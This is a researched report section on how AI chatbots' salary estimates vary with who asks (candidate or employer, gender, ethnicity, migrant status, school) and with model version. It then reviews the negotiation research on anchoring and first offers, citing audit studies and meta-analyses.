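The existing studies are too limited to show which sectors have the largest errors. OpenAI tested ChatGPT on occupations from across the economy but published only combined results, and the model was looking up official figures. Van der Linden and colleagues covered 41 occupations, using salaries from invented profiles. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* compared salaries with US statistics for 16 occupations and found that Llama 3 recommended considerably higher pay than GPT-3.5 did. One model's estimates may therefore be biased upward when another's are not.

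Researchers could run a better test by asking several models about all of the roughly 830 occupations in OEWS, then reporting both the mean signed error and the mean absolute percentage error for each of the 22 major groups. They should ask each question in a few everyday phrasings, with search on and off. Four phrasings would mean about 6,640 questions per model, a modest number for an automated test.

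Researchers should ask for the median but also compare each answer with the mean. If the estimates for managers were too high as medians but accurate as means, the models would be giving the mean instead of the median, which is easier to fix than a general tendency to exaggerate managers' pay. Repeating the test with job titles that employers actually use would also help.

OEWS can't settle the question about AI salaries because its occupational categories don't separate AI titles from others. Payroll records with job titles could settle it. A quicker first step would be to compare the Bar-Ilan researchers' existing 22,044 estimates with the salaries employers offered, which are in the same visa files. If the gap between AI and non-AI jobs stayed close to 7.5 points, it could not be explained mainly by a premium missing from the prevailing wage.

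## Why do different people get different figures for the same job?

A chatbot's pay figure depends partly on who seems to be asking. In a 2024 test, four versions of ChatGPT all recommended a higher opening salary when the candidate asked than when the employer did, with a median difference of up to $25,000. In 2026, four newer models all recommended higher salaries to men than to equally qualified women. Mentioning a pay figure in the prompt, such as a previous salary, can change the answer even more.

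The evidence comes from audit studies, in which researchers send a model many near-identical prompts and change one detail to see whether the answer changes. This method can detect differences between answers without official pay data, but it can't show which answer is closer to what the job pays. In most of these audits, researchers asked the model what salary to request or offer, so they tested negotiating advice rather than salary estimates. None of the audits measured what people did with the advice.

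### Candidates and employers

In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT about the same hire, writing half of the prompts as the candidate and half as the hiring manager. The job was Program Manager II at Google in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the candidate was a recent graduate with two years of relevant internship experience. Every prompt asked "what should my opening offer be?" and told the model to reply with only a single base salary figure.

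The researchers also varied the candidate's university, major and pronouns, which produced 7,600 different prompts. In June 2024 they sent each prompt 13 times to each of four versions of ChatGPT, for a total of 395,200 queries. Every version recommended more to the candidate than to the employer:

| ChatGPT version | Median difference | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | $7,500 | $4,321 |
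| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | $20,000 | $13,369 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | $25,000 | $22,907 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | $23,000 | $22,357 |

If both sides followed GPT-4 Turbo's typical advice in this test, they would start $25,000 apart because each described the same facts from its own side. That gap is almost as large as the one in Payscale's example, where the software developer and the hiring manager would have started $28,400 apart only because they relied on different sources.

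A chatbot that gives a candidate and an employer different figures is not necessarily wrong. Candidates usually have reason to open above the salary they expect, and employers below it, so a good human adviser would also give them different numbers. Geiger and colleagues ask whether the difference is "concerning or expected" and leave the question open.

The differences between versions are harder to defend. For the same job and the same wording, GPT-4 Turbo's median gap between the two sides was more than three times that of the oldest version. At least some of the versions must have produced a gap that was too large or too small.

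The test also doesn't show what causes the gap. A model may start from the same estimate of what the job pays, then add a margin for the candidate and subtract one for the employer. Or the wording may change the estimate itself, perhaps because candidates and managers tend to write about pay in different places. Researchers could find out by asking the model what the job pays, once as the candidate and once as the manager. If the answers matched, the two sides would disagree only about tactics, but if they differed, the two sides would enter the negotiation with different ideas of the market rate, and each would have a reason to think the other unreasonable.

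### The version of the model

The version of ChatGPT could matter even more than which side asks for advice. GPT-4o's recommendations to candidates averaged $34,028 more than those of the June 2023 version, an increase of roughly a third. Wages for service workers in the information industry grew about 2% over the same period, according to official statistics, so rising pay can't explain the increase. The paper's tables agree with one another and support the $34,028 figure, although its text gives $20,197.

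GPT-4o also recommended about $20,000 more than GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released the month before. The increase was almost the same for candidates and employers. If a candidate and an employer had both used GPT-4o and met halfway between its recommendations, they would have settled about $25,000 higher than if both had used the June 2023 version.

The two sides may also use different versions. On average, a candidate who followed GPT-4o and an employer who followed the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 would have started about $43,800 apart. If they had swapped versions, a candidate who spoke first would have asked for about $8,100 less than the employer was about to offer.

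At the time, free users could send GPT-4o about ten queries every three hours before ChatGPT automatically switched them to GPT-3.5. Someone who asked the same question before and after reaching the limit could have received a figure about $30,400 lower the second time.

These versions are more than two years old, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to current models. But candidates and employers now have many more models to choose from, and the two sides may use different ones.

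### Degrees and invented universities

The candidate's major had a large effect in all four versions. On average, naming computer science raised the recommendation by $5,991 compared with naming no major, while naming history lowered it by $12,558. In GPT-4 Turbo, the difference between computer science and literature was about $28,000.

ChatGPT may have recommended lower pay for history and literature graduates because the job differed, rather than because it undervalued them. The prompts described the job as a project "requiring expertise in" the candidate's major, so changing the major also changed the job. A project that needs a historian might pay less than one that needs a programmer. The researchers also included a made-up major, "Xyzzy", which lowered the recommendation by $2,030 on average, less than economics ($3,973) or nursing ($5,980) did.

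The results for universities are more informative, because changing the university didn't change the job. Naming Harvard raised the recommended salary by $7,100 on average, and MIT, Stanford and Princeton each raised it by between about $4,900 and $6,100. Berkeley had the next largest effect, but added only $1,858. Some employers pay more for graduates of famous universities, so we can't tell from this test whether these premiums were too large.

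A degree from Hogwarts, the school of magic in the Harry Potter books, added $1,397 to the suggested salary, slightly more than one from Northwestern University did. A degree from Cambridge State University, which Louisiana closed in 1998 as a diploma mill, added $801. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the models may have confused Cambridge State with the University of Cambridge.

The prompt discouraged that kind of response by telling the model to give only a figure. The oldest version often ignored this instruction. About 64% of its answers to candidates were much longer than a single figure, and some of these advised the user to do more research or gave a range. The three newer versions almost always returned only a number, without any warning that the figure was uncertain or that something in the question was wrong.

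### Men and women

Geiger and colleagues found only small differences by gender. When the candidate asked, all four versions recommended a higher salary for candidates who gave their pronouns as he/him than for those who gave she/her, by about $1,000, or 1%, on average. When the hiring manager asked, the difference between "he" and "she" wasn't statistically significant in any version. The largest difference involving pronouns was $3,936, in favor of candidates who gave they/them over those who gave none.

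Newer models can have much larger gender gaps. In two studies for *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 86,000 queries about job negotiations, changing the signs of the candidates' gender while keeping their qualifications and circumstances the same.

The first study used 6,000 queries written as if by job candidates who stated their gender. The invented candidates were 35 or 45 years old and were negotiating for jobs as marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants. The researchers based the prompts on how mid-level and senior professionals had used an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. For every combination of age and job, the recommended salaries were higher for men than for women. The average gap was $2,408 (95% confidence interval, $2,097 to $2,720).

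In the second study, only first names and pronouns indicated gender. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model recommended a target salary and a salary range. All four recommended higher targets for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

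The average gap across the four models was $5,820, but Claude's results raised it considerably. Since each model received the same number of queries, the average for the other three works out at about $2,500. Born and colleagues emphasize the gap's consistent direction over its average size. The two studies used different prompts and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that a name has a larger effect than a stated gender.

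A single user would be unlikely to notice even the larger gaps, because the models' answers also varied for other reasons. The gender gap was between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman about 54% of the time for the model with the smallest gap and 65% for the model with the largest. A woman who received a low figure couldn't tell whether her name was the reason unless she repeated the question many times with different names.

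The recommended ranges were also wider for men, by $2,961 on average. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, while GPT-5.4-mini's spanned $57,618 and $55,093. Born and colleagues interpret this as encouraging men to consider more possible outcomes. A simpler explanation is that ranges tend to widen as their midpoint rises, so the higher targets may partly explain the wider ranges.

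A model can give men a wider range without advising them to settle for less. If Claude's ranges were centered on its target salaries, both ends would be higher for men, the bottom by about $12,500 and the top by about $19,400.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the audit of invented worker profiles, in which three of four models had a typical gender gap of zero. That audit compared median salaries, which can hide small differences because models tend to give round numbers. Geiger and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT mostly recommended salaries in steps of $5,000. In their tests, more than half of the statistically significant differences between pronouns had a median difference of zero. If a model recommends $135,000 to most men and most women but $140,000 to a slightly larger share of men than women, the means will differ even though the medians are identical.

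### What else to negotiate for

Born and colleagues found that the models recommended different priorities to men and women for the parts of a job offer other than salary. In the first study, the models chose which terms to mention. Advice to women accounted for most mentions of childcare support (80%) and parental leave (69%). Advice to men accounted for most mentions of client engagement (89%), severance packages (64%) and stock options or other equity (61%). Standard benefits, such as health insurance and retirement plans, came up about equally often for men and women.

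In the second study, each model ranked the same 25 terms from most to least important for the candidate. The models ranked 10 terms higher for women and 14 higher for men, and only wellness programs showed no significant difference. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.32 times as high for women as for men, and 2.26 times as high for parental leave. For equity and relocation assistance, the odds were about 1.6 times as high for men as for women.

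The researchers also asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with being a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more strongly people linked a term to caregiving, the more the models tended to favor it for women, with an absolute correlation of 0.71. The differences are therefore unlikely to be random, but this doesn't show where in the models' training they came from.

One objection is that the models may be predicting what people want. If women on average value flexible work more than men do, advice that puts it first may suit more women than it misleads. Born and colleagues reply that the prompts said nothing about the candidate's preferences or family, and that applying a group's average to an individual is statistical discrimination even when the average is accurate. They also cite research in which the gap between men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly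 terms shrank once people could see how much pay those terms would cost them in the long term.

The objection is more plausible for the other terms than for salary, because few people would prefer lower pay for the same job if everything else were equal. The models recommended lower targets to women than to men with the same qualifications. Those targets could be forecasts, since women in many occupations do earn less, or precautions in case employers react badly to women who ask for more. But they were given as advice, and if women followed it, it could help preserve the pay gap that such a forecast would be based on.

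Born and colleagues did not test whether women would follow the recommendations, and they acknowledge that any effect on pay depends on users doing so. They also acknowledge that the results apply to particular models, three kinds of job and an American setting. All the names in the second study were stereotypically White, so it could not test whether race changes the gap.

### Ethnicity and migrant status

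In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) tested ethnicity and migrant status as well as gender. In a typical prompt, the user opened with a sentence such as "I am a Hispanic person" or "I am a refugee", then said they were applying for a junior or senior specialist position in Denver in 2024 and asked what base salary to request as an initial offer. The prompts covered business administration, engineering, law, medicine and social sciences, and again required a single dollar figure.

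The researchers asked each question 30 times with each of four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus. They compared the answers for men with those for women, each ethnic group with the others, and expatriates, migrants and refugees with one another. Of the 400 comparisons, 111 showed a statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20.

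The models often recommended lower salaries to women, people of color and refugees, and higher ones to expatriates. But the results varied by model and job, and almost three-quarters of the comparisons had no statistically significant difference. Even a small difference can be significant if a model gives almost the same figure all 30 times. The paper plots the dollar amounts but doesn't list them.

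The differences were most consistent when the researchers combined identities. They built a "Male Asian expatriate" from the sex, ethnicity and migrant status with the highest average recommendations, and a "Female Hispanic refugee" from those with the lowest. In new tests, the models recommended significantly more to the male Asian expatriate in 35 of 40 cases. These two were the most extreme pair the researchers could build from their categories, so most users would presumably see smaller differences.

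A model may also infer something about a person's career from their migrant status. "Expatriate" suggests a professional whom an employer has sent or recruited abroad, while "refugee" may suggest someone whose qualifications are hard to transfer. An adviser who made these assumptions might recommend a lower opening figure to the refugee. But in these prompts both were applying for the same position, and the model had to answer with a single number, so it could not check any such guess.

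The same identities barely affected the models' performance on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as physics and philosophy. When the researchers told the models to take on each identity, scores differed significantly in only five of 720 comparisons, and in only two after a correction for the number of tests. A company that checked its model for bias only with such questions could easily miss differences in salary advice.

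Few people would state their sex, ethnicity and migrant status when asking about a salary, but Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may already have this information. Two people could then ask the same question and get different figures without knowing why. The study didn't test chatbots with memory, so this remains a prediction.

### Names and the real pay gap

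Earlier research found that a first name could change a recommended salary. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 the same biographies with 320 different first names. Within an occupation, average recommendations differed by up to 1.8% between men and women, and by up to 5% between groups defined by both race and gender. Some gaps were larger when the models saw only a name. For surgeons, Llama 3's recommendations ranged from 10% below average for Black women's names to 13% above average for White men's names.

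The study also compared these gaps with US earnings. In the 16 occupations with usable data, the official median earnings of men and women differed by 13.03% on average, while the models' recommended salaries differed by about 1% or less. Across eight combinations of race and gender, the gap between the highest and lowest figures was 63% in the official data but no more than 5% in the models' recommendations.

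The models therefore did not come close to reproducing the pay gaps in the US workforce. But the official figures compare people who may have different experience, hours and employers. The study compared candidates who differed only in name, so even a gap as small as 1% could only be due to the name.

### A number in the prompt

A pay figure in the prompt can have a much larger effect than a name. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 what initial salary a mid-sized firm should offer a named candidate with three years of experience. Some prompts also gave the candidate's previous salary. Averaged across men's and women's names, the recommended offers were:

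| Job | Offer without a previous salary | Previous salary in the prompt | Offer with the previous salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard | $28,340 | $42,397 | $44,043 |
| Software developer | $69,565 | $105,000 | $109,953 |
| Lawyer | $68,283 | $128,000 | $129,293 |

When GPT-4 was given a previous salary, it recommended 1% to 5% more. This almost doubled the offer for the lawyer.

Including the previous salary in the prompt also nearly eliminated the gender gap. When the prompt gave only a name and the job, the recommended offer was $3,638 higher for male lawyers than for female ones. Adding the candidate's age and experience widened the gap to $5,235. When the previous salary was added too, the offer was $605 higher for the women.

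Salinas and colleagues call the previous salary an anchor. In people, anchoring is usually considered a bias because even an irrelevant number can influence judgments. But a previous salary is relevant to what a candidate will accept, so GPT-4's response to it could be reasonable. The researchers would have needed to add an irrelevant number to show that the model was anchoring in the stricter sense.

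Equal treatment in the prompt also doesn't guarantee a fair salary. The men and women in this test had the same previous salary. If a woman's last employer had underpaid her, a model that added a few percent to her old salary would carry the underpayment into the new job.

The other side's opening figure can also influence models. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models negotiated with each other over 161 items from online classified ads. One model played the seller and another the buyer, each with its own target price. In some negotiations, the researchers told the seller to open above its target.

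Opening higher raised the agreed price for all four models tested, by an average of between about 26% and 44% of the gap between the two sides' targets. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. With no special instructions, the seller opened at $2,550 and they agreed on $2,150. When the researchers told the seller to open higher, it started $200 higher, at $2,750, and they agreed on $2,450, which was $300 more than before.

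The opening price may not explain the whole increase. An instruction to open high could also make a model bargain harder throughout the negotiation, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects. A test that set the opening price and left the other instructions unchanged would measure its effect more directly.

Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced its effect but didn't eliminate it for any of the four models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better as buyers. QwQ lost less from the high opening than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from, and lost nothing on average when warned. OpenAI's o1 resisted better than GPT-4o only when warned. In another apartment negotiation, the seller opened at $2,850 and the buyer knew about the tactic. GPT-4o agreed to pay $2,400, while o1 got the price down to $1,950.

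These negotiations weren't over salaries, and the models had no outside source for a fair price. But if a candidate shows a chatbot a low offer and asks what to counter with, the model may treat the offer as a guide to what the job pays and recommend a lower counteroffer than it would have without seeing the offer.

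## How does the first number named affect a negotiated salary?

The first number named in a negotiation usually pulls the final price towards it. In experiments, people who opened with a more ambitious offer got better prices when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals and left the other side less satisfied. Almost all of this evidence comes from role-play and classroom exercises, and much of it is about buying and selling things rather than setting pay.

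### What anchoring is

In the best-known demonstration of this anchoring effect, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%, although the wheel had nothing to do with the answer.

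Most numbers in a negotiation are more informative than a spin of a wheel. Orr and Guthrie (2006) point out in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* that a house's list price usually conveys something about its market value, so a buyer is right to consider it. Problems arise when the buyer relies on it too heavily or uses a number that doesn't apply, such as Honolulu's median home price for a small house in Des Moines. A chatbot that gives a Canadian an American salary supplies an anchor much like the Honolulu price.

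### Why people anchor

The older of the two main explanations, insufficient adjustment, is that people start from the anchor and move away from it until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a manager thinks anything from $80,000 to $90,000 would be reasonable for a job. The manager would work down to $90,000 if the candidate asked for $100,000, but only up to $80,000 if the candidate asked for $70,000.

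If this explanation is right, people who have less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025). They recommend discarding the current version of the model but still consider some form of adjustment the most promising explanation.

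The other explanation is selective accessibility. When people consider whether an anchor could be right, they think of facts that fit it, and those facts influence their estimate. HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* gives the example of real estate agents. A high list price drew their attention to a house's spacious rooms or new roof, and away from its small yard or old furnace. Similarly, a manager who hears a high salary request might think of the candidate's rare skills, and one who hears a low request might think of the gaps in the candidate's experience.

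An experiment about Berlin's Brandenburg Gate supports this theory. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 meters. The number influenced later estimates of the gate's height much more than estimates of its width, so having a number in mind can't be the whole explanation. But the theory has problems too. Röseler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues that reports failures to replicate one of its key results.

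Another, simpler explanation may be that people learn from the first offer. They seldom know the other side's reservation price, which is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. Oesch and Galinsky explain in *First offers in negotiations*, a review of the early research, that people use the first offer to estimate it. A manager who offers more after hearing a high request may sensibly infer that the candidate has other options.

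### The classic negotiation experiments

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) describes three experiments in which one person played a buyer and another a seller. Whoever made the first offer got the better price, whether the pair negotiated face to face or by email. Oesch and Galinsky report that the first offer explained more than half of the variation in final prices in simulated negotiations between experienced managers.

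In all three experiments, the advantage of going first disappeared when the person receiving the offer concentrated on information that conflicted with it. Recipients in one experiment thought about what the other side would do if the negotiation failed, in another about the other side's reservation price, and in the third about their own target.

A chatbot's salary estimate could work in the same way. If an employer opens at $80,000, a candidate with a target of $95,000 from a chatbot may be less influenced by the offer. If the chatbot's estimate was $78,000, the offer will look generous and the candidate may accept it. An estimate could weaken the effect of an employer's anchor or reinforce it, depending on whether the estimate is too high or too low. This is an inference from the 2001 experiments, whose participants had no chatbot.

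### What 90 studies found

Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Their averages were:

| What the studies measured | Average effect | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Price for the side that went first, compared with going second | g = 0.42 | 80 |
| Relationship between the first offer and the final price | r = 0.62 | 53 |
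| Price after an ambitious first offer, compared with a moderate one | g = 1.14 | 187 |
| Chance of a deal after an ambitious first offer | g = −0.42 | 13 |
| The other side's feelings after an ambitious first offer | g = −0.40 | 41 |

The statistic g is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical result lies from the average. If the salaries agreed in an exercise had a standard deviation of $5,000, a g of 0.42 would mean that candidates who went first got $2,100 more on average, and a g of 1.14 would mean that ambitious candidates got $5,700 more than moderate ones. A standard conversion suggests that an effect of −0.42 on the chance of a deal would raise the failure rate from 10% to about 19%.

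The advantage of going first is the least certain of these results. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which can inflate an average. Petrowsky and colleagues used seven methods to look for this bias, and four produced a corrected estimate for going first. Three of those were close to zero (−0.13, −0.03 and 0.10), and the fourth was 0.32. In the $5,000 example, the effect of going first would range from a loss of $650 to a gain of $1,600.

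The effect of an ambitious offer was more robust. Two correction methods reduced it, to 0.56 and 0.32, but three others left it unchanged. The estimates for the two drawbacks hardly changed, although the one for failed deals is based on only seven studies. According to the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, the negotiation scholar Max Bazerman objects that researchers have sometimes left failed negotiations out of their results, and that participants may be keener to reach a deal than real negotiators are. Both problems would make ambitious offers look safer than they are.

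The figure of 1.14 also depends on how far apart the ambitious and moderate offers were. Petrowsky and colleagues found that each extra 1% between them added about 0.045 to the effect. A 10% gap would therefore have an effect of about 0.45, and it would take a gap of roughly 25% to reach 1.14. If a chatbot's error raised a candidate's request by 10%, 0.45 would be the better estimate of its effect.

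The researchers excluded anchors from outside the negotiation, such as random numbers and third-party estimates. A chatbot's estimate is a third-party estimate until someone proposes it in the negotiation, so the meta-analysis can help predict what happens after a candidate asks for $95,000, but not whether seeing a chatbot's estimate of $95,000 would lead the candidate to ask for it.

### Simple and complicated negotiations

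First offers had smaller effects on price when people negotiated over more than one issue. The average effect was 1.17 with one issue, 0.35 with two and 0.71 with three or more. The figure for two issues may be the lowest because it comes from only five studies. The correlation between first offer and final price was 0.67 when one side's gain was entirely the other's loss, and 0.42 when the two sides wanted the same thing on some issues or could trade one issue for another.

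The number of issues being negotiated made no statistically significant difference to the advantage of making the first offer, or to the advantage of ambitious offers over moderate ones. The opening figure may still matter less for a salary than in haggling over a single price, because many job negotiations also cover remote work, the start date, a bonus or shares. An employer that can't raise the salary might offer an extra week of vacation, for example.

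Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two experiments in which online participants played buyers. In the simpler one, 1,052 people tried to buy a pharmaceutical plant for no more than $25 million. The seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million, and rejected anything lower until the buyer had made four counteroffers. In the other experiment, 1,069 people negotiated several terms of the sale of a café.

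Higher opening offers led to higher counteroffers in both experiments, from the first round to the last. They also made buyers expect the negotiation to fail and think worse of the relationship. The effect on counteroffers was larger for the plant than for the café, which supports the idea that complexity weakens anchoring. But the seller never conceded, so the buyers' last counteroffers are only a rough substitute for agreed prices. The seller also always made the first offer, so the experiments could not test whether going first is better than going second.

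The buyers then answered questions about their thoughts and feelings. Anger best explained why high openings made them expect failure and dislike the relationship. Neither of the main theories of anchoring explained these reactions as well. Buyers who faced a higher opening reported thinking less about the plant's good points, although selective accessibility predicts they would think about them more. They were also less likely to feel they had adjusted too little. The researchers suggest that very high openings annoyed buyers too much for them to dwell on the plant's advantages.

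### Why 0.62 does not mean 62 cents of every dollar

The correlation r measures how closely two numbers move together, not how much one changes when the other changes by a dollar. The correlation would be 1 even if every extra $1,000 a candidate requested added exactly $100 to the agreed salary, only a tenth of the increase requested.

The share that carries over from one number to the next is called the pass-through. To calculate it from a correlation, you also need to know how widely each number varies:

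pass-through = r × (standard deviation of final prices ÷ standard deviation of first offers)

If final prices varied half as much as first offers, a correlation of 0.62 would mean that each extra dollar in the first offer went with about 31 cents more in the final price. If they varied a fifth as much, it would be about 12 cents. The square of the correlation, 38%, is also easy to misread as a share of each dollar. It is the share of the variation in final prices that differences in first offers account for.

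It's easy to mistake a correlation for the average effect of each extra dollar. The Program on Negotiation's *The Enduring Power of Anchors* describes the result of Orr and Guthrie's earlier meta-analysis as that effect, but the meta-analysis combined correlations, which don't give the effect per dollar without the standard deviations.

Some experiments give dollar amounts, so it is possible to calculate the pass-through directly. The figures below are from studies that Orr and Guthrie describe:

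| Who made the decision | Change in the anchor | Change in the result | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock jurors awarding damages | Lawyer's request rose from $100,000 to $700,000 | $331,205 | 55% |
| Business students buying a used truck | Tip about the seller's other buyer rose from $15,000 to $20,000 | $1,623 | 32% |
| Insurance professionals settling a claim | Policy limit rose from $150,000 to $500,000 | $28,241 | 8% |

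The truck experiment is the most similar to using a chatbot. Before negotiating, each buyer privately received a tip about what another purchaser would pay, and the seller did not choose the number. Buyers who received the highest tip paid the most. The tip was relevant information, so paying more after a higher one was not necessarily a mistake, but a buyer who received a wrong tip could not have known it was wrong.

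Correlations may also partly reflect other causes. People who open high may have better alternatives or bargain harder, and either could raise the final price. The comparisons between ambitious and moderate offers avoid this problem because researchers set the opening figures.

### A joking request for $100,000

In an experiment published in 2011, Todd Thorsteinson, a psychologist at the University of Idaho, tested anchoring on salaries by asking 206 students to imagine hiring an administrative assistant who had earned $29,000 in her last job. In one version, when asked about pay, she joked that she would like $100,000 but was really just looking for something fair. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Cracking the Right Joke Benefits Salary Negotiations* reports that students who read the joke offered an average of $35,385, while those who saw only her previous salary offered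 $32,463.

The joke therefore raised offers by $2,922, or 9%. But $100,000 is about $67,500 more than the students would otherwise have offered, so offers rose by only about 4% of that difference. A second experiment, with 150 students, added a request for $1 million. Fradera (2011) writes in *Extreme numbers influence initial salary offers* that students found this number as plausible as $100,000, and that both led to higher offers. Evidently, offers do not keep rising in proportion to the request.

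The previous salary may have been an anchor too. Without the joke, the students offered 12% more than the candidate used to earn. GPT-4 similarly recommended offers 1% to 5% above a candidate's previous salary, although for other jobs.

These experiments probably make high requests look safer than they are. Fortune's *Salary negotiation* (2012) points out that the students could not decide against hiring the candidate. In the same article, the economist Rachel Croson warns that the most common response to an extreme opening offer is to walk away. Thorsteinson used a joke because a serious request for $100,000 might have made the candidate seem arrogant. Someone who repeats a chatbot's overestimate will usually mean it, so Thorsteinson's results may not show how recruiters would react.

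### Precise figures

Chatbots can return an exact figure such as $93,600, a round one such as $135,000, or a range. Each can affect a negotiation differently.

An exact number is usually a stronger anchor than a round one. An offer of $4,983, for example, tends to draw lower counteroffers than an offer of $5,000. *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic* (Thorsteinson, 2021) found that people who knew about the tactic were still affected by it. Warnings about high opening prices did reduce their effect on language models.

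Clark and Thorsteinson (2020), in *Rationales in Salary Negotiations Decrease Counteroffers*, found that both a precise figure and an explanation lowered counteroffers. It made no difference whether the explanation cited a constraint or disparaged something. These results suggest that a company offering $87,340 "because of our budget" might face a lower counteroffer than one that simply offered $87,000.

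A very precise opening figure can also backfire. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (2016) describes five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs, who negotiated over real estate, jewelry, cars and jobs. The more precise the opening figure, the more it influenced amateurs. Some precision also increased its influence on experts, but a very precise figure influenced them less because they took it as a sign of incompetence. This drop disappeared when the person making the offer gave a reason that made them seem competent.

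The source of a candidate's figure may therefore matter as much as the figure itself. An experienced recruiter may be unimpressed by a nurse who asks for exactly $93,600, but the same number looks researched if the nurse explains that it was the national median in official statistics for May 2024. A figure that a chatbot recalls from training comes without such an explanation, and its precision is not evidence of accuracy, since ADP's model predicted hourly pay to the cent even for a fictional job, apprentice wizard.

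### Ranges

When a candidate asks for "$90,000 to $100,000", the employer may consider both numbers, not just the lower one. Ames and Mason (2015), in *Tandem Anchoring*, found in five studies that people often use both ends of a range to guess the lowest figure the other side would accept. A range can also make a very low counteroffer seem rude. Depending on how wide and extreme they were, some ranges got better terms without harming the relationship, and others improved the relationship without worsening the terms.

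A candidate who hopes for $95,000 could ask for $95,000 to $100,000, with the target at the bottom of the range. If the candidate asks for $90,000 to $100,000 instead, the employer can infer that $90,000 might be enough. If the employer uses both ends of the range to estimate the candidate's minimum, the first range should produce a higher offer.

Chatbots can recommend much wider ranges than this. In the audit by Born and colleagues, the ranges from Claude and GPT-5.4-mini spanned more than $50,000 on average. Ames and Mason's example of a range offer, $7,200 to $7,600 for a car, spans less than 6% of the price. A candidate who gave an employer a $50,000 range would reveal very little about the salary they wanted, and the bottom of the range could be far below what the candidate would accept.

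The wording around the number may matter too. A candidate can present the same proposal as an offer ("I can bring my experience to this role for $95,000") or as a request ("I'm asking for $95,000 for this role"). *Open to offers, but resisting requests* (2019) found that people resist a first proposal more when it is framed as a request, which is how most candidates talk about salary.

### Fixed budgets

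Role-play negotiations usually give the participants some room to agree, but a real employer may have a firm limit. Suppose a manager plans to offer $88,000 and can't go above $92,000. A candidate who asks for $95,000 might bring the offer closer to $92,000. If a chatbot's estimate leads the candidate to ask for $110,000 instead, the offer still can't exceed $92,000, and the manager is more likely to look for someone else.

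Laboratory studies are a poor guide to how much real budgets limit anchoring. In Petrowsky and colleagues' experiments, thinking about financial limits explained little of the buyers' behavior, but the researchers acknowledge that this could be due to the artificial setting, in which buyers spent imaginary money and had no boss to answer to. Fradera suggests that employers can guard against anchoring with defined pay ranges and clear criteria for offers.

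Expertise alone may not protect negotiators from anchors. Orr and Guthrie expected anchors to have less influence on experienced negotiators and on people with good information, but found only partial support for either idea. A recruiter who hires for the same job every month should still be harder to influence than a student deciding for the first time what to pay an administrative assistant.

### Who should name a figure first?

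A recruiter usually knows the salary budget, so the Program on Negotiation advises most candidates to wait for an offer rather than risk asking for too much or too little, even though research on first offers might seem to favor speaking first. *When your anchor sinks your boat* (2017) describes how going first can hurt the less informed side. If the employer would have paid $100,000 and the candidate opens at $85,000 because a chatbot's figure was out of date, the candidate has anchored the negotiation in the employer's favor.

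Oesch and Galinsky report that people in a weaker position, such as the candidate in a typical job negotiation, are less likely to make the first offer. They also report that when people had no market information, the most effective opening offers were slightly beyond what the other side would accept, but not so extreme that the other side ignored them. They predict that someone with up-to-date market information could aim for this point more accurately. A good salary estimate might give a candidate that information.

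According to Columbia Business School's *Surprising secret behind negotiating win*, whoever makes the first offer needs to know how much the market, the other side and they themselves value what is being negotiated. At best, a chatbot's salary estimate gives the candidate the market rate. It can't show how badly the employer needs to fill the job or how much the manager has left to spend.

### After the employer has made an offer

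If the employer offers $85,000 first, a candidate's request for $95,000 is a counteroffer. Most of the first-offer results then describe how the employer's offer influences the candidate. The 2001 experiments suggest that the candidate can resist that influence by focusing on a target or on the employer's limits, but they don't show how much a counteroffer would raise the employer's next offer.

Asking for too much may also be less risky once an employer has made an offer. In most experiments, a failed negotiation leaves both sides with nothing. But an employer that receives a high counteroffer can repeat its original offer, and managers withdraw offers far less often than candidates fear, according to a literature review cited by UCLA Anderson Review.

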